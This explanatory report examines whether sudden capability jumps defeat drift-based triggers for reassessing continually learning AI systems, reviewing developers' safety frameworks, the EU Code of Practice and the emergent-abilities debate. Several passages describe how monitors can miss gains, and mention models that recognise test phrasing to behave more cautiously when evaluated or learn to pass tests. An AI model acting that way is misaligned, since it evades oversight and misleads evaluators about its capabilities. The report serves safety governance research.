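# Whether sudden capability jumps defeat reassessment triggers that watch for gradual change

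## What is a drift-based trigger, and what would it mean for a jump to defeat it?

A drift-based trigger is a rule for deciding when to repeat the safety assessment of an AI system that keeps learning after release. Operators cannot repeat a thorough assessment after every change, so they take a quick measurement at regular intervals and order a new assessment once the result has moved a set distance from its value at the last assessment. The rule works only if dangerous capabilities grow slowly enough, and show up clearly enough in the quick measurement, to leave time for a response. Researchers disagree about whether they do, because some abilities have appeared abruptly as AI models grew larger or were trained for longer.

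### Systems that keep learning after release

Until recently, this problem rarely came up. A developer trained a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text, and the basis of today's chatbots and coding assistants), froze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then tested and released it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that because the weights were frozen, people used the same model that evaluators had tested, so the results held until the next version.

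Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels at which a released system can learn. Within one session, it accumulates information from the conversation and loses it when the session ends. With an external store, it can save notes or skills for use in later sessions while its weights stay fixed. At the deepest level, its weights change in response to experience. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, add workflows. An agent (a model that acts by running programs or editing files) may turn a series of steps that worked once into a procedure it follows from then on.

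Stored notes have practical advantages over repeated fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, can wipe out general abilities and offers no reliable way to undo a mistake, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). Notes can still make a large difference to an agent's results. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and reorganises its stored memory. Harvey, which uses such agents for legal work, found that completion rates were about six times as high with dreaming.

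Cursor, which makes programming tools, does update the weights of its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company adjusts them based on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Its engineers first test each version for regressions, meaning things the model has become worse at, but a dangerous capability would be something it had become better at.

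Determining whether a system has reached a dangerous capability takes a full assessment, which is thorough and costly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers, contrasts automated question sets, which run quickly but give limited insight, with slower methods that yield stronger evidence. The slower methods include red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from the model, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

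Large uplift studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a trial testing whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks, which researchers took until almost a year after the model's release to design and complete. But evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get only days.

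If a system keeps learning, its assessment may also be out of date by the time it is finished. An assessment that takes 20 business days, on a system updated weekly, describes a version four updates old. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test after every update, but consider this infeasible when a system changes often and differently for each user. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns that under constant testing, the tests become part of what the system learns from, and it may learn to pass them rather than to be safe.

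### The trigger, with an example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent. Every Monday it fine-tunes the agent on the previous week's work with users, and between updates the agent keeps notes. Nobody set out to teach it to attack software. But some of its users are security researchers, and an agent that gets better at fixing flaws may get better at finding and exploiting them. (Both Pacchiardi and colleagues and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative use a coding assistant that picks up exploit techniques from legitimate work as an illustration.)

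The company has set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required. Here it is the ability to find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in widely used software without expert help. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers expect developers to revise such thresholds as AI and society change.

A full assessment against that threshold takes the company six weeks. So every Friday its engineers run a short probe instead. They give the agent 100 small programs, each with one planted flaw, and count the flaws it finds. The score is the monitored metric, the inexpensive measurement that an operator takes repeatedly between full assessments. At the last full assessment the agent was safely below the threshold and scored 30. The assessors estimate that an agent at the threshold would score about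 50. The company's drift-based trigger orders a new full assessment once the score has risen 10 points since the last one, which means at 40. The remaining distance, from 40 to 50, is the safety margin. (All the numbers are invented.)

The 50 is the weakest of these figures, since nobody has seen this agent at the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to get such an estimate from data. They define uplift, U, as the performance of people working with the AI divided by the performance of people working without it, and suggest fitting a regression on older models for which both uplift and ordinary benchmark scores are known:

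U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much uplift changes with that score. For a new minor version, the developer would then need only the benchmark scores, and would reserve human trials for spot checks and cases where the forecast exceeds a set level. The coefficients come from older models, so the forecast will be too low if a new version gives more uplift than those models did at the same benchmark scores.

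The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state and to be re-evaluated automatically if it strays too far. In January 2026 the Initiative considered the idea not yet fully developed, but company policies and EU rules already contain related triggers. The margin is often the vaguest part of these triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for mentioning a "safety buffer" without describing what it is.

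A jump is a capability gain between two consecutive checks that is larger than the safety margin, which here is 10 points. If the last score was below 40 and the agent has since gained less than 10 points' worth of ability, it is still below 50. So as long as the score tracks the capability, growth without jumps cannot take the agent past the threshold before the trigger fires. A jump can, depending on where the agent starts. A gain of 12 points takes an agent from 39 to 51, past the threshold, but it takes an agent at 32 only to 44, where the trigger fires in time.

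Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends on the margin and on how often the company checks. Suppose the agent improves steadily by 3 points a week. It gains less than half a point between daily checks, 3 points between weekly checks, and 12 points between checks four weeks apart. The 12-point gain is a jump, even though the growth is steady. A 6-point gain overnight would not be a jump, because it is within the margin. The margin also has to cover any gains during the six-week full assessment, unless the company stops the agent from learning in that time.

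### Late alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fail in two ways, and the first is a late alarm. If the score is 38 one Friday and 57 the next, the trigger fires, but the agent has already crossed the threshold, perhaps days earlier. The company at least knows that something has happened, and it was unaware for no longer than the interval between two checks.

Now suppose the score goes 33, 34, 33 over three weeks, while the agent learns to combine several minor flaws in a large program into one working attack. The probe contains only small programs with one flaw each, so it does not test this skill. The agent crosses the threshold, but the score moves too little to fire the trigger, resulting in a missed alarm. The company may not find out until the next scheduled assessment, or until someone uses the agent for an attack.

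More frequent checks or a wider margin make a late alarm less likely. But if the probe doesn't measure the agent's new skill, running it every day instead of every week won't prevent a missed alarm. An alarm can also be missed without a jump. The agent could acquire the skill in small steps over six months, and the score would be just as flat.

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) reports a case in which one metric barely changed while capability grew. It compares agents that learned from stored experience with a static version. With one learning method, capability rose by 11.9 points, while the share of attacks on the agent that succeeded fell by 2.2 points. Attack success measures security and wasn't used as a proxy for capability, so no trigger failed here. But an operator tracking that number would not have seen the capability gain in it.

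The agent's own behaviour can also keep a score flat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a model that learns to recognise the formal phrasing of tests and responds to it more cautiously. The score would then reflect how the agent behaves when tested rather than in ordinary use.

### What "sudden" can mean

Arguments about sudden abilities often confuse three questions: whether the change was sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the monitored metric showed it. The term "emergent ability" has encouraged this confusion. It usually means an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict. CSET observes that the formal definition in the 2022 paper that popularised the term requires only that the ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It does not require suddenness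 or unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both.

A change can be sharp without being unpredictable, and the reverse is also true. If the company plans to give its coding agent a powerful debugging tool next Monday, it can expect a sharp improvement and schedule a full assessment for that day, regardless of the trigger. If the agent instead improves slowly for reasons nobody foresaw, the trigger still works, because it relies on repeated measurement rather than a forecast. Unpredictability therefore does not defeat a trigger by itself, but it does harm when the change is also sharp and the operator had no reason to check more often or set a wider margin. The prediction also has to come before the change. CSET notes that some sharp gains looked predictable under smoother scores, but researchers devised those scores only after discovering the gains.

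*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains how a model's overall training loss (its average error in predicting text) can fall smoothly while individual abilities arrive abruptly. Each ability affects only part of the text, and the abrupt gains come at different times, so they blend into a smooth average. A trigger based on training loss could therefore fail to fire when the one ability that matters changes sharply.

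The meaning of "sudden" also depends on whether ability is plotted against model size, training steps or time since deployment. On a plot against model size, every point is a separately trained model, and a sudden change means that models below a certain size fail at a task that larger ones can do. No single system went through the change. On a plot against training steps, the points are successive saved copies of one network, and the change happened between two of them. A plot against time since deployment shows how one system in use changes from week to week.

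Most of the evidence concerns model size and training steps, where Barez and colleagues report sharp changes on many individual tasks. A drift-based trigger watches for change over time since deployment. How much of this evidence applies depends on how the system learns. Weekly fine-tuning is more training, so findings about training steps apply to the coding agent at least qualitatively, though the agent trains on far less data than the original model did. Findings about size become relevant if the company replaces the underlying model with a larger one, but the company would know it was doing so and could order a full assessment at once. Neither set of findings is much of a guide when an agent improves by writing better notes or saving skills. Such an agent takes no training steps, so a trigger on training loss or training compute could not fire however capable the agent became.

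*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) contains one of the few series of measurements along the third axis. Every 20 steps, it measured the share of attacks that succeeded against agents learning from their own experience in a household environment. The share rose sharply at first and then levelled off at a high value, although all the stored experience came from harmless tasks. These measurements are of behaviour, and dangerous capabilities may not follow the same course. If they did, most of an operator's evenly spaced checks would come after the largest change.

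Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that any forecast of how a learning system will develop assumes that small differences in its state or experiences lead to small differences in what it becomes. They think it plausible that learning AI systems sometimes violate this assumption, as chaotic systems such as the weather do, though how often is an open empirical question. A single pair of nearly identical copies that drift far apart would demonstrate a violation, but the possibility can't be ruled out by testing, however many runs show no such divergence.

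## Which triggers are in use, and where do they assume gradual change?

Developers wrote most of their published rules for a cycle in which they train a model, test it, release it and start on the next one. Learning after release fits this cycle awkwardly, and the rules usually treat it as "fine-tuning" or "an updated version". Some rules base reassessment on computation and some on months elapsed, while the newest leave staff to judge whether a model is much more capable than the last one they assessed. Anthropic's rule needs the longest treatment because the company once set numbers for both the trigger and the margin, then later dropped most of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 rewrite, safety frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

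### Anthropic's first rule

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The company defined effective compute as roughly the computation needed to train a model without any improvements in technique, and tracked it through measures such as the model's average error on a set of test text.

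Anthropic made the tests easier than the dangerous tasks themselves, so that a model would trip them before reaching the capability threshold. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute, which it called a safety buffer. With that gap, a model that would first trip the tests at effective compute E would reach the threshold at 6E. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below E, finds nothing, and tests it again just below 4E. The model now trips the tests, and it is a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, away from the threshold. Training can safely continue during the testing as long as it adds less than 50% to the effective compute.

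The fourfold step and the sixfold buffer are both measured in compute, but the danger lies in capability. The scheme works only if models show warning signs well before they acquire the dangerous capability and Anthropic knows roughly how long before. If a model went from failing the easy tests to having that capability within a single fourfold step, the warning would come too late despite the sixfold buffer.

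Anthropic warned that performance might not scale linearly with compute in the middle of training, and it planned for a model passing the threshold during a run. Staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company would then revise the policy, for instance by testing more often. It also expected that more dangerous capability levels might require a test at every twofold increase in compute.

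In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, posted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold gap. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This is an unusually direct statement of the assumption of gradual change behind these triggers, but the review offers no data to support it.

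The version of the policy that took effect that month dropped the sixfold requirement and lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the company had found that quarterly testing led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. These are reasonable grounds, since a rushed assessment can also miss a capability. But together the two changes allowed a model to change more between assessments, with no stated safety margin to account for this.

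### Effective compute as a trigger

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. A model met this standard after a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. If neither condition held and the officer did not order an assessment, no further testing was necessary.

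By this version, effective compute rested on performance at relevant tasks. An increase of K meant that a newly pretrained model (one that has finished its main training on text, before fine-tuning) had improved as much as the baseline model would have if Anthropic had multiplied its training compute by K. In symbols, let f(C) be the score that the baseline method reaches with training compute C. If the baseline model used C₀ and the new model scores s, then

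K = f⁻¹(s) / C₀

and the trigger fires when K reaches 4. For example, suppose the baseline scores 40, and the same method with four times the compute would score 46. A new model, trained with only twice the compute but on better data, also scores 46. Its effective compute has risen fourfold, and Anthropic must assess it. (These numbers are invented.)

The measure is useful because it puts bigger training runs and better methods on one scale, which a developer can check during training. Anthropic planned to calculate it from a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called this an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

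Because the trigger converts scores to compute, it can miss a jump in capability. Where f rises steeply, a large gain in score corresponds to a small increase in compute. Suppose increasing compute by half would raise the baseline method's score from 40 to 70. A new model that scores 70 then has a K of only 1.5, so the trigger does not fire, even though the jump is visible in the test scores. The rule treats equal ratios of compute as equal steps in risk, which is sound only if capability rises fairly evenly with compute.

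Averaging over datasets can hide a jump, as it can with training loss. For example, say the mix contains ten equally weighted datasets, and the average score normally rises by 6 points with each fourfold increase in compute. If a model gains 30 points on the one dataset that matters and nothing on the other nine, the average rises by only 3 points, which corresponds to a K of about 2. The trigger therefore misses the jump, at least until a later increase or a scheduled date prompts the next assessment.

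Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no more precise metric for its effect. The category also covered better prompting and agent scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). But elapsed months are a good measure of capability gains only if improvements arrive at a fairly steady and known rate.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example is fine-tuned every week. The policy defined effective compute for pretrained models, so the fine-tuning would not count toward it. The only automatic trigger would be the calendar, which would fire after about 26 updates. If the agent started at 30 on the probe and gained 3 points a week, it would pass the threshold score of 50 in the seventh week through gradual gains alone.

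Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and decide on its result within about a month after the trigger fired. The assessors had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so the standard explicitly excluded surprises. It did include headroom for foreseeable gains, in case a customer fine-tuned the model in the following months or a thief stole the weights and improved them. Anthropic admitted that it could not estimate such gains well, and asked for informal forecasts of how much the model would improve before the next round of assessment.

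Version 2.2 also relied on abilities appearing in a particular order. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. This works if models master such tasks before they can automate AI research, with enough time in between for at least one assessment.

Two provisions made the policy more cautious than its trigger alone. If the assessors could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. If a model was only just below, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step. These provisions help with a model that the company has just assessed, but not when a model's capabilities change without prompting a new assessment.

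### What Anthropic uses now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the policy no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports.

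Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either judgement. Staff can therefore respond to a worrying result that an average would hide, which the old formula did not require them to do, but outsiders cannot know in advance what change would trigger an analysis. For internal models, the 30 days begin when the company decides that the risk has grown, so if staff are slow to recognise a sudden gain, the deadline is later too.

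The periodic reports are a backstop, but a weaker one when progress is faster. Anthropic uses an illustrative baseline of a ninefold rise in effective compute per year to explain what a doubling in the speed of progress would mean. At the baseline rate, effective compute triples in six months. At double the rate, which the company works out as 81-fold per year, it rises ninefold in six months, which is more than the entire old buffer. The former compute trigger would have fired sooner as progress accelerated, whereas an interval set in months stays the same unless someone shortens it.

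Anthropic treats that doubling as a threshold in its own right if automated AI research plausibly caused much of it and the trend points to further acceleration. The threshold covers both observed and expected doublings. The comparison requires a baseline rate and the fastest extended progress over at least three generations of models, so it suits sustained acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

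The move towards judgement is partly a response to problems with the full assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it found that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly exceeding Opus 4.5, regardless of the threshold assessments' results.

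The response to a trigger has also changed, and even one that fires in time is now more certain to lead to an analysis than to a halt. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, because a pause by one developer could let those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and remains free to pause in others.

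### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's models and is closer in form to a drift-based trigger. Google carries out a full assessment, called a "critical capability assessment", before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first makes a less extensive check, the "material capability change assessment", typically at the end of a post-training run (fine-tuning after the main training). Staff compare the new version with the last fully assessed one on measures such as size and general benchmark scores. They order another full assessment if the model has meaningful new capabilities or is materially better, and if they also believe the change could materially undermine the case for accepting its risks.

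General benchmarks could easily miss a narrow skill such as chaining software flaws into an attack. At the screening stage, Google's framework allows but does not require light versions of its "early warning evaluations", which test dangerous capabilities directly. If staff skip these, screening could miss the skill and no alarm would be raised.

Early warning evaluations are central to the full assessment, and Google compares their results with "alert thresholds". It sets these slightly below the critical capability levels, so that a model triggers an alert if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google publishes no figure for the safety margin between the two. If the rate of progress suggests that the margin has become too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

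This adjustment can handle progress that speeds up over several rounds, but not the first large jump, because nothing before the jump shows that the margin is too small. If a model has gained 5 points between consecutive assessments so far, a margin of 8 looks sufficient. A gain of 12 may then take the model from below the alert threshold to above the critical level, and Google can widen the margin only afterwards.

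The April 2026 version added a second set of thresholds, "tracked capability levels", for significant harms that fall short of the most severe. One concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically reassesses the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. A lower threshold gives earlier notice if models spend some time between it and the higher one, which again assumes fairly gradual growth.

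### OpenAI's rule for unexpected gains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025. In a document for regulators published in May 2026, the company described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's framework has two tiers of testing. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that may mean a model has reached the capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower checks, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory studies. Every covered model must go through the scalable evaluations before release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds,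 the group may choose not to ask for one.

OpenAI adopted this design partly because it was releasing better models more often. It said that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. If so, training compute has become a less reliable sign of what a model can do, which strengthens the case for testing capabilities directly.

OpenAI's framework sets no regular interval for testing, so much depends on which updates it covers. It covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes in how people can use an existing model. It also covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". No other company rule described here makes surprise a reason to test, but someone has to notice the surprise before OpenAI's rule applies. For a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold,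 OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly.

For an agent that is updated every week, the step most likely to fail is deciding whether an update is large enough to test. Each update looks small, so OpenAI may never run the automated tests on it that would have revealed a jump. Testing every update would solve most of this problem, but the proxies that the tests measure might still not track the capability.

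OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may reveal more later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, adds that the company applies safety margins, without stating their size, and that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Like Anthropic's similar provision, these precautions apply once a model has reached an assessment.

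OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an agent that surpasses human research scientists. If OpenAI doesn't recognise the leading indicator, months of very fast progress will have passed before the lagging indicator can confirm that the model is Critical.

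### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, is a voluntary code that AI developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its triggers are in the safety and security chapter.

Under Measure 1.2, developers should run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points and may define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation a model uses when answering, or affordances (what the model can do in its surroundings, such as using tools). If the results are concerning, the developer must widen the assessment or carry out a full one. Measure 3.5 adds monitoring after release, using evidence such as user reports.

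Measure 7.6 governs the model report, in which a developer justifies to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. OpenAI has built part of this into its own process by recording the foreseeable conditions under which a justification might stop holding.

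The Code leaves the intervals and the margins to the developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might set them. It bases margins on how uncertain the results are and calls for estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers. Its tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A model that can do this only for two-hour challenges is two doublings short of the tier, which is reassuring as long as it does not make both doublings between checks.

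How a jump would defeat the EU rule depends on the trigger points a developer picks. If the points are set by time or compute, the light tests might detect a jump late, or miss it if they cover the wrong skills. If the tests missed it, the duty to update the report would not help, because flat scores would give the developer no reasonable grounds for doubt. The six-month update would then be the main safeguard until monitoring found signs of the jump.

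Triggers based on access or affordances depend much less on gradual growth, since a developer can test a planned change, such as a new tool, before making it. When a deliberate change to a model calls for an updated report, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to finish the full assessment for that report before putting the change on the market. A company that updates an agent every week and takes six weeks to complete an assessment could not do this for each update, so it would have to argue that the justification still holds after most of its updates. And when the agent improves by writing better notes during its work, nobody makes a deliberate change that could trigger a test.

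## Are sudden abilities an artefact of how tests are scored?

The dispute over sudden abilities grew out of BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. Larger models did steadily better on most tasks, but on some, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. The researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour.

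### The original reports

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected examples of sudden abilities from BIG-bench and other work. In most of its graphs of scores against training compute, scores stay at the level of random guessing and then rise as compute increases.

Their best-known example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters (another name for weights), and Google's LaMDA at every size below 68 billion. The next-largest GPT-3 model after the 13-billion one had 6.7 billion parameters and took about half as much compute to train. Anthropic's first rule, which required a test after every fourfold increase in compute, would not have required one between those two models.

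Other abilities appeared only in much larger models. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they suggested, so the failure of the largest existing model had been little help in predicting what a larger one could do.

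The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. A developer therefore can't assume that its models lack a skill because they were trained with less compute than another family needed to learn it.

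Many of the tests gave credit only for an answer that matched the target exactly. Wei and colleagues also warned that such scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", an objection that later became famous. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick an option.

### How steady gains can look sudden

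In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a mathematical model. Suppose a task has k steps and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was right, and so on. If each of these chances equals p, then

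P(success) = p × p × … × p = pᵏ

In long addition, the steps correspond roughly to the digits of the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, following the curve (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the probability of getting k tokens right is that probability raised to the power k. For large k, the score for complete answers stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply, even though the model's average error falls smoothly throughout.

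Here is the calculation for a task of 50 steps, as the error rate per step halves three times:

| Error rate per step | Average number of steps right, out of 50 | Chance of getting all 50 right | Longest task with at least a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 5% | 47.5 | 8% | 13 steps |
| 2.5% | 48.8 | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 49.4 | 53% | 55 steps |

The average number of correct steps barely changes, while the chance of getting every step right rises about a hundredfold. For small error rates e, the success rate (1 − e)ᵏ is close to exp(−ke), so each halving of e takes roughly the square root of the success rate. The square root of 0.5% is about 7%, and the square root of 28% is about 53%.

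The last column follows from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it can complete tasks of up to about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Small improvements on single steps, which look like diminishing returns on a short test, can therefore add up to large gains on long tasks.

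Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. An agent with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of solving none of 100 test tasks, but it would solve about 50 of 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues give this as a second reason why small models seem to lack an ability entirely. Their third reason is that researchers have tested too few large models to see the rest of the curve.

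Multiple-choice scoring creates a jump even without a chain of steps. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options, and the probability of the right one rises from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52 as models grow. The first three models score 0 and the fourth scores 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between the probability and 1, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.23 (lower is better). The score on a whole test jumps only if the right option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size.

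### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for complete answers, accuracy on answers four or five digits long showed the familiar sharp rise with model size. They then rescored the same answers by counting the tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each one. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

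They also generated more questions and found that all four models beat chance even with all-or-nothing scoring. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula pᵏ predicts.

The rescoring used identical answers, so the difference in shape can only have come from the scoring. But each curve has only four points, one per model. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and Wei and colleagues reported the jump at 13 billion parameters, inside that gap. The result shows that partial credit reveals progress below the jump, but it gives much less information about how evenly the ability grew between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

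Their second test covered BIG-bench as a whole. To find possible jumps, they divided the difference between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). A family scoring 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 gets a value of 4, while one scoring 0, 1, 2, 1 and 40 gets 40. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the usual multiple-choice grade.

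That share would mean little if nearly all tasks used only those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under other metrics too. They also took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

Chance may explain some of the reported jumps too. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks by their count, with around 40 metrics and 10 model families, and a search through that many combinations will turn up some odd curves. (They put the total at about a million combinations, though these figures multiply to 88,000.)

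The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was to create jumps in models that process images, where nobody had reported any. Small networks of different sizes were trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the score was the share of images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images appeared abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

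The image experiments show that a strict score is enough to produce an apparently emergent ability. They can't show that strict scoring caused any particular jump in a language model. The evidence for that comes from the rescored arithmetic and the LaMDA tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be products of the analysis.

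### What the formula assumes

The formula pᵏ holds only if every step is equally hard for the model, within a task and across tasks, and the model cannot recover from a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but find that the approximation still matches the general shape of the reported curves. That match is not precise enough for an operator to infer an agent's success rate at a 50-step attack from its success rate at single steps.

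Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right on average, but 99% on half its tasks and 91% on the other half. Its chance of completing 50 steps is 61% on the first kind of task and under 1% on the second, or 31% overall. If it got 95% of steps right on every task, its chance would be 8%. Halving the error rates on both kinds raises overall success from 31% to 44%, whereas halving a uniform 5% error rate raises it from 8% to 28%. Differences between tasks therefore make the first successes appear earlier and the curve less steep.

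AI agents that attempt the same task repeatedly tend to get the same result each time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's tests in which agents either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

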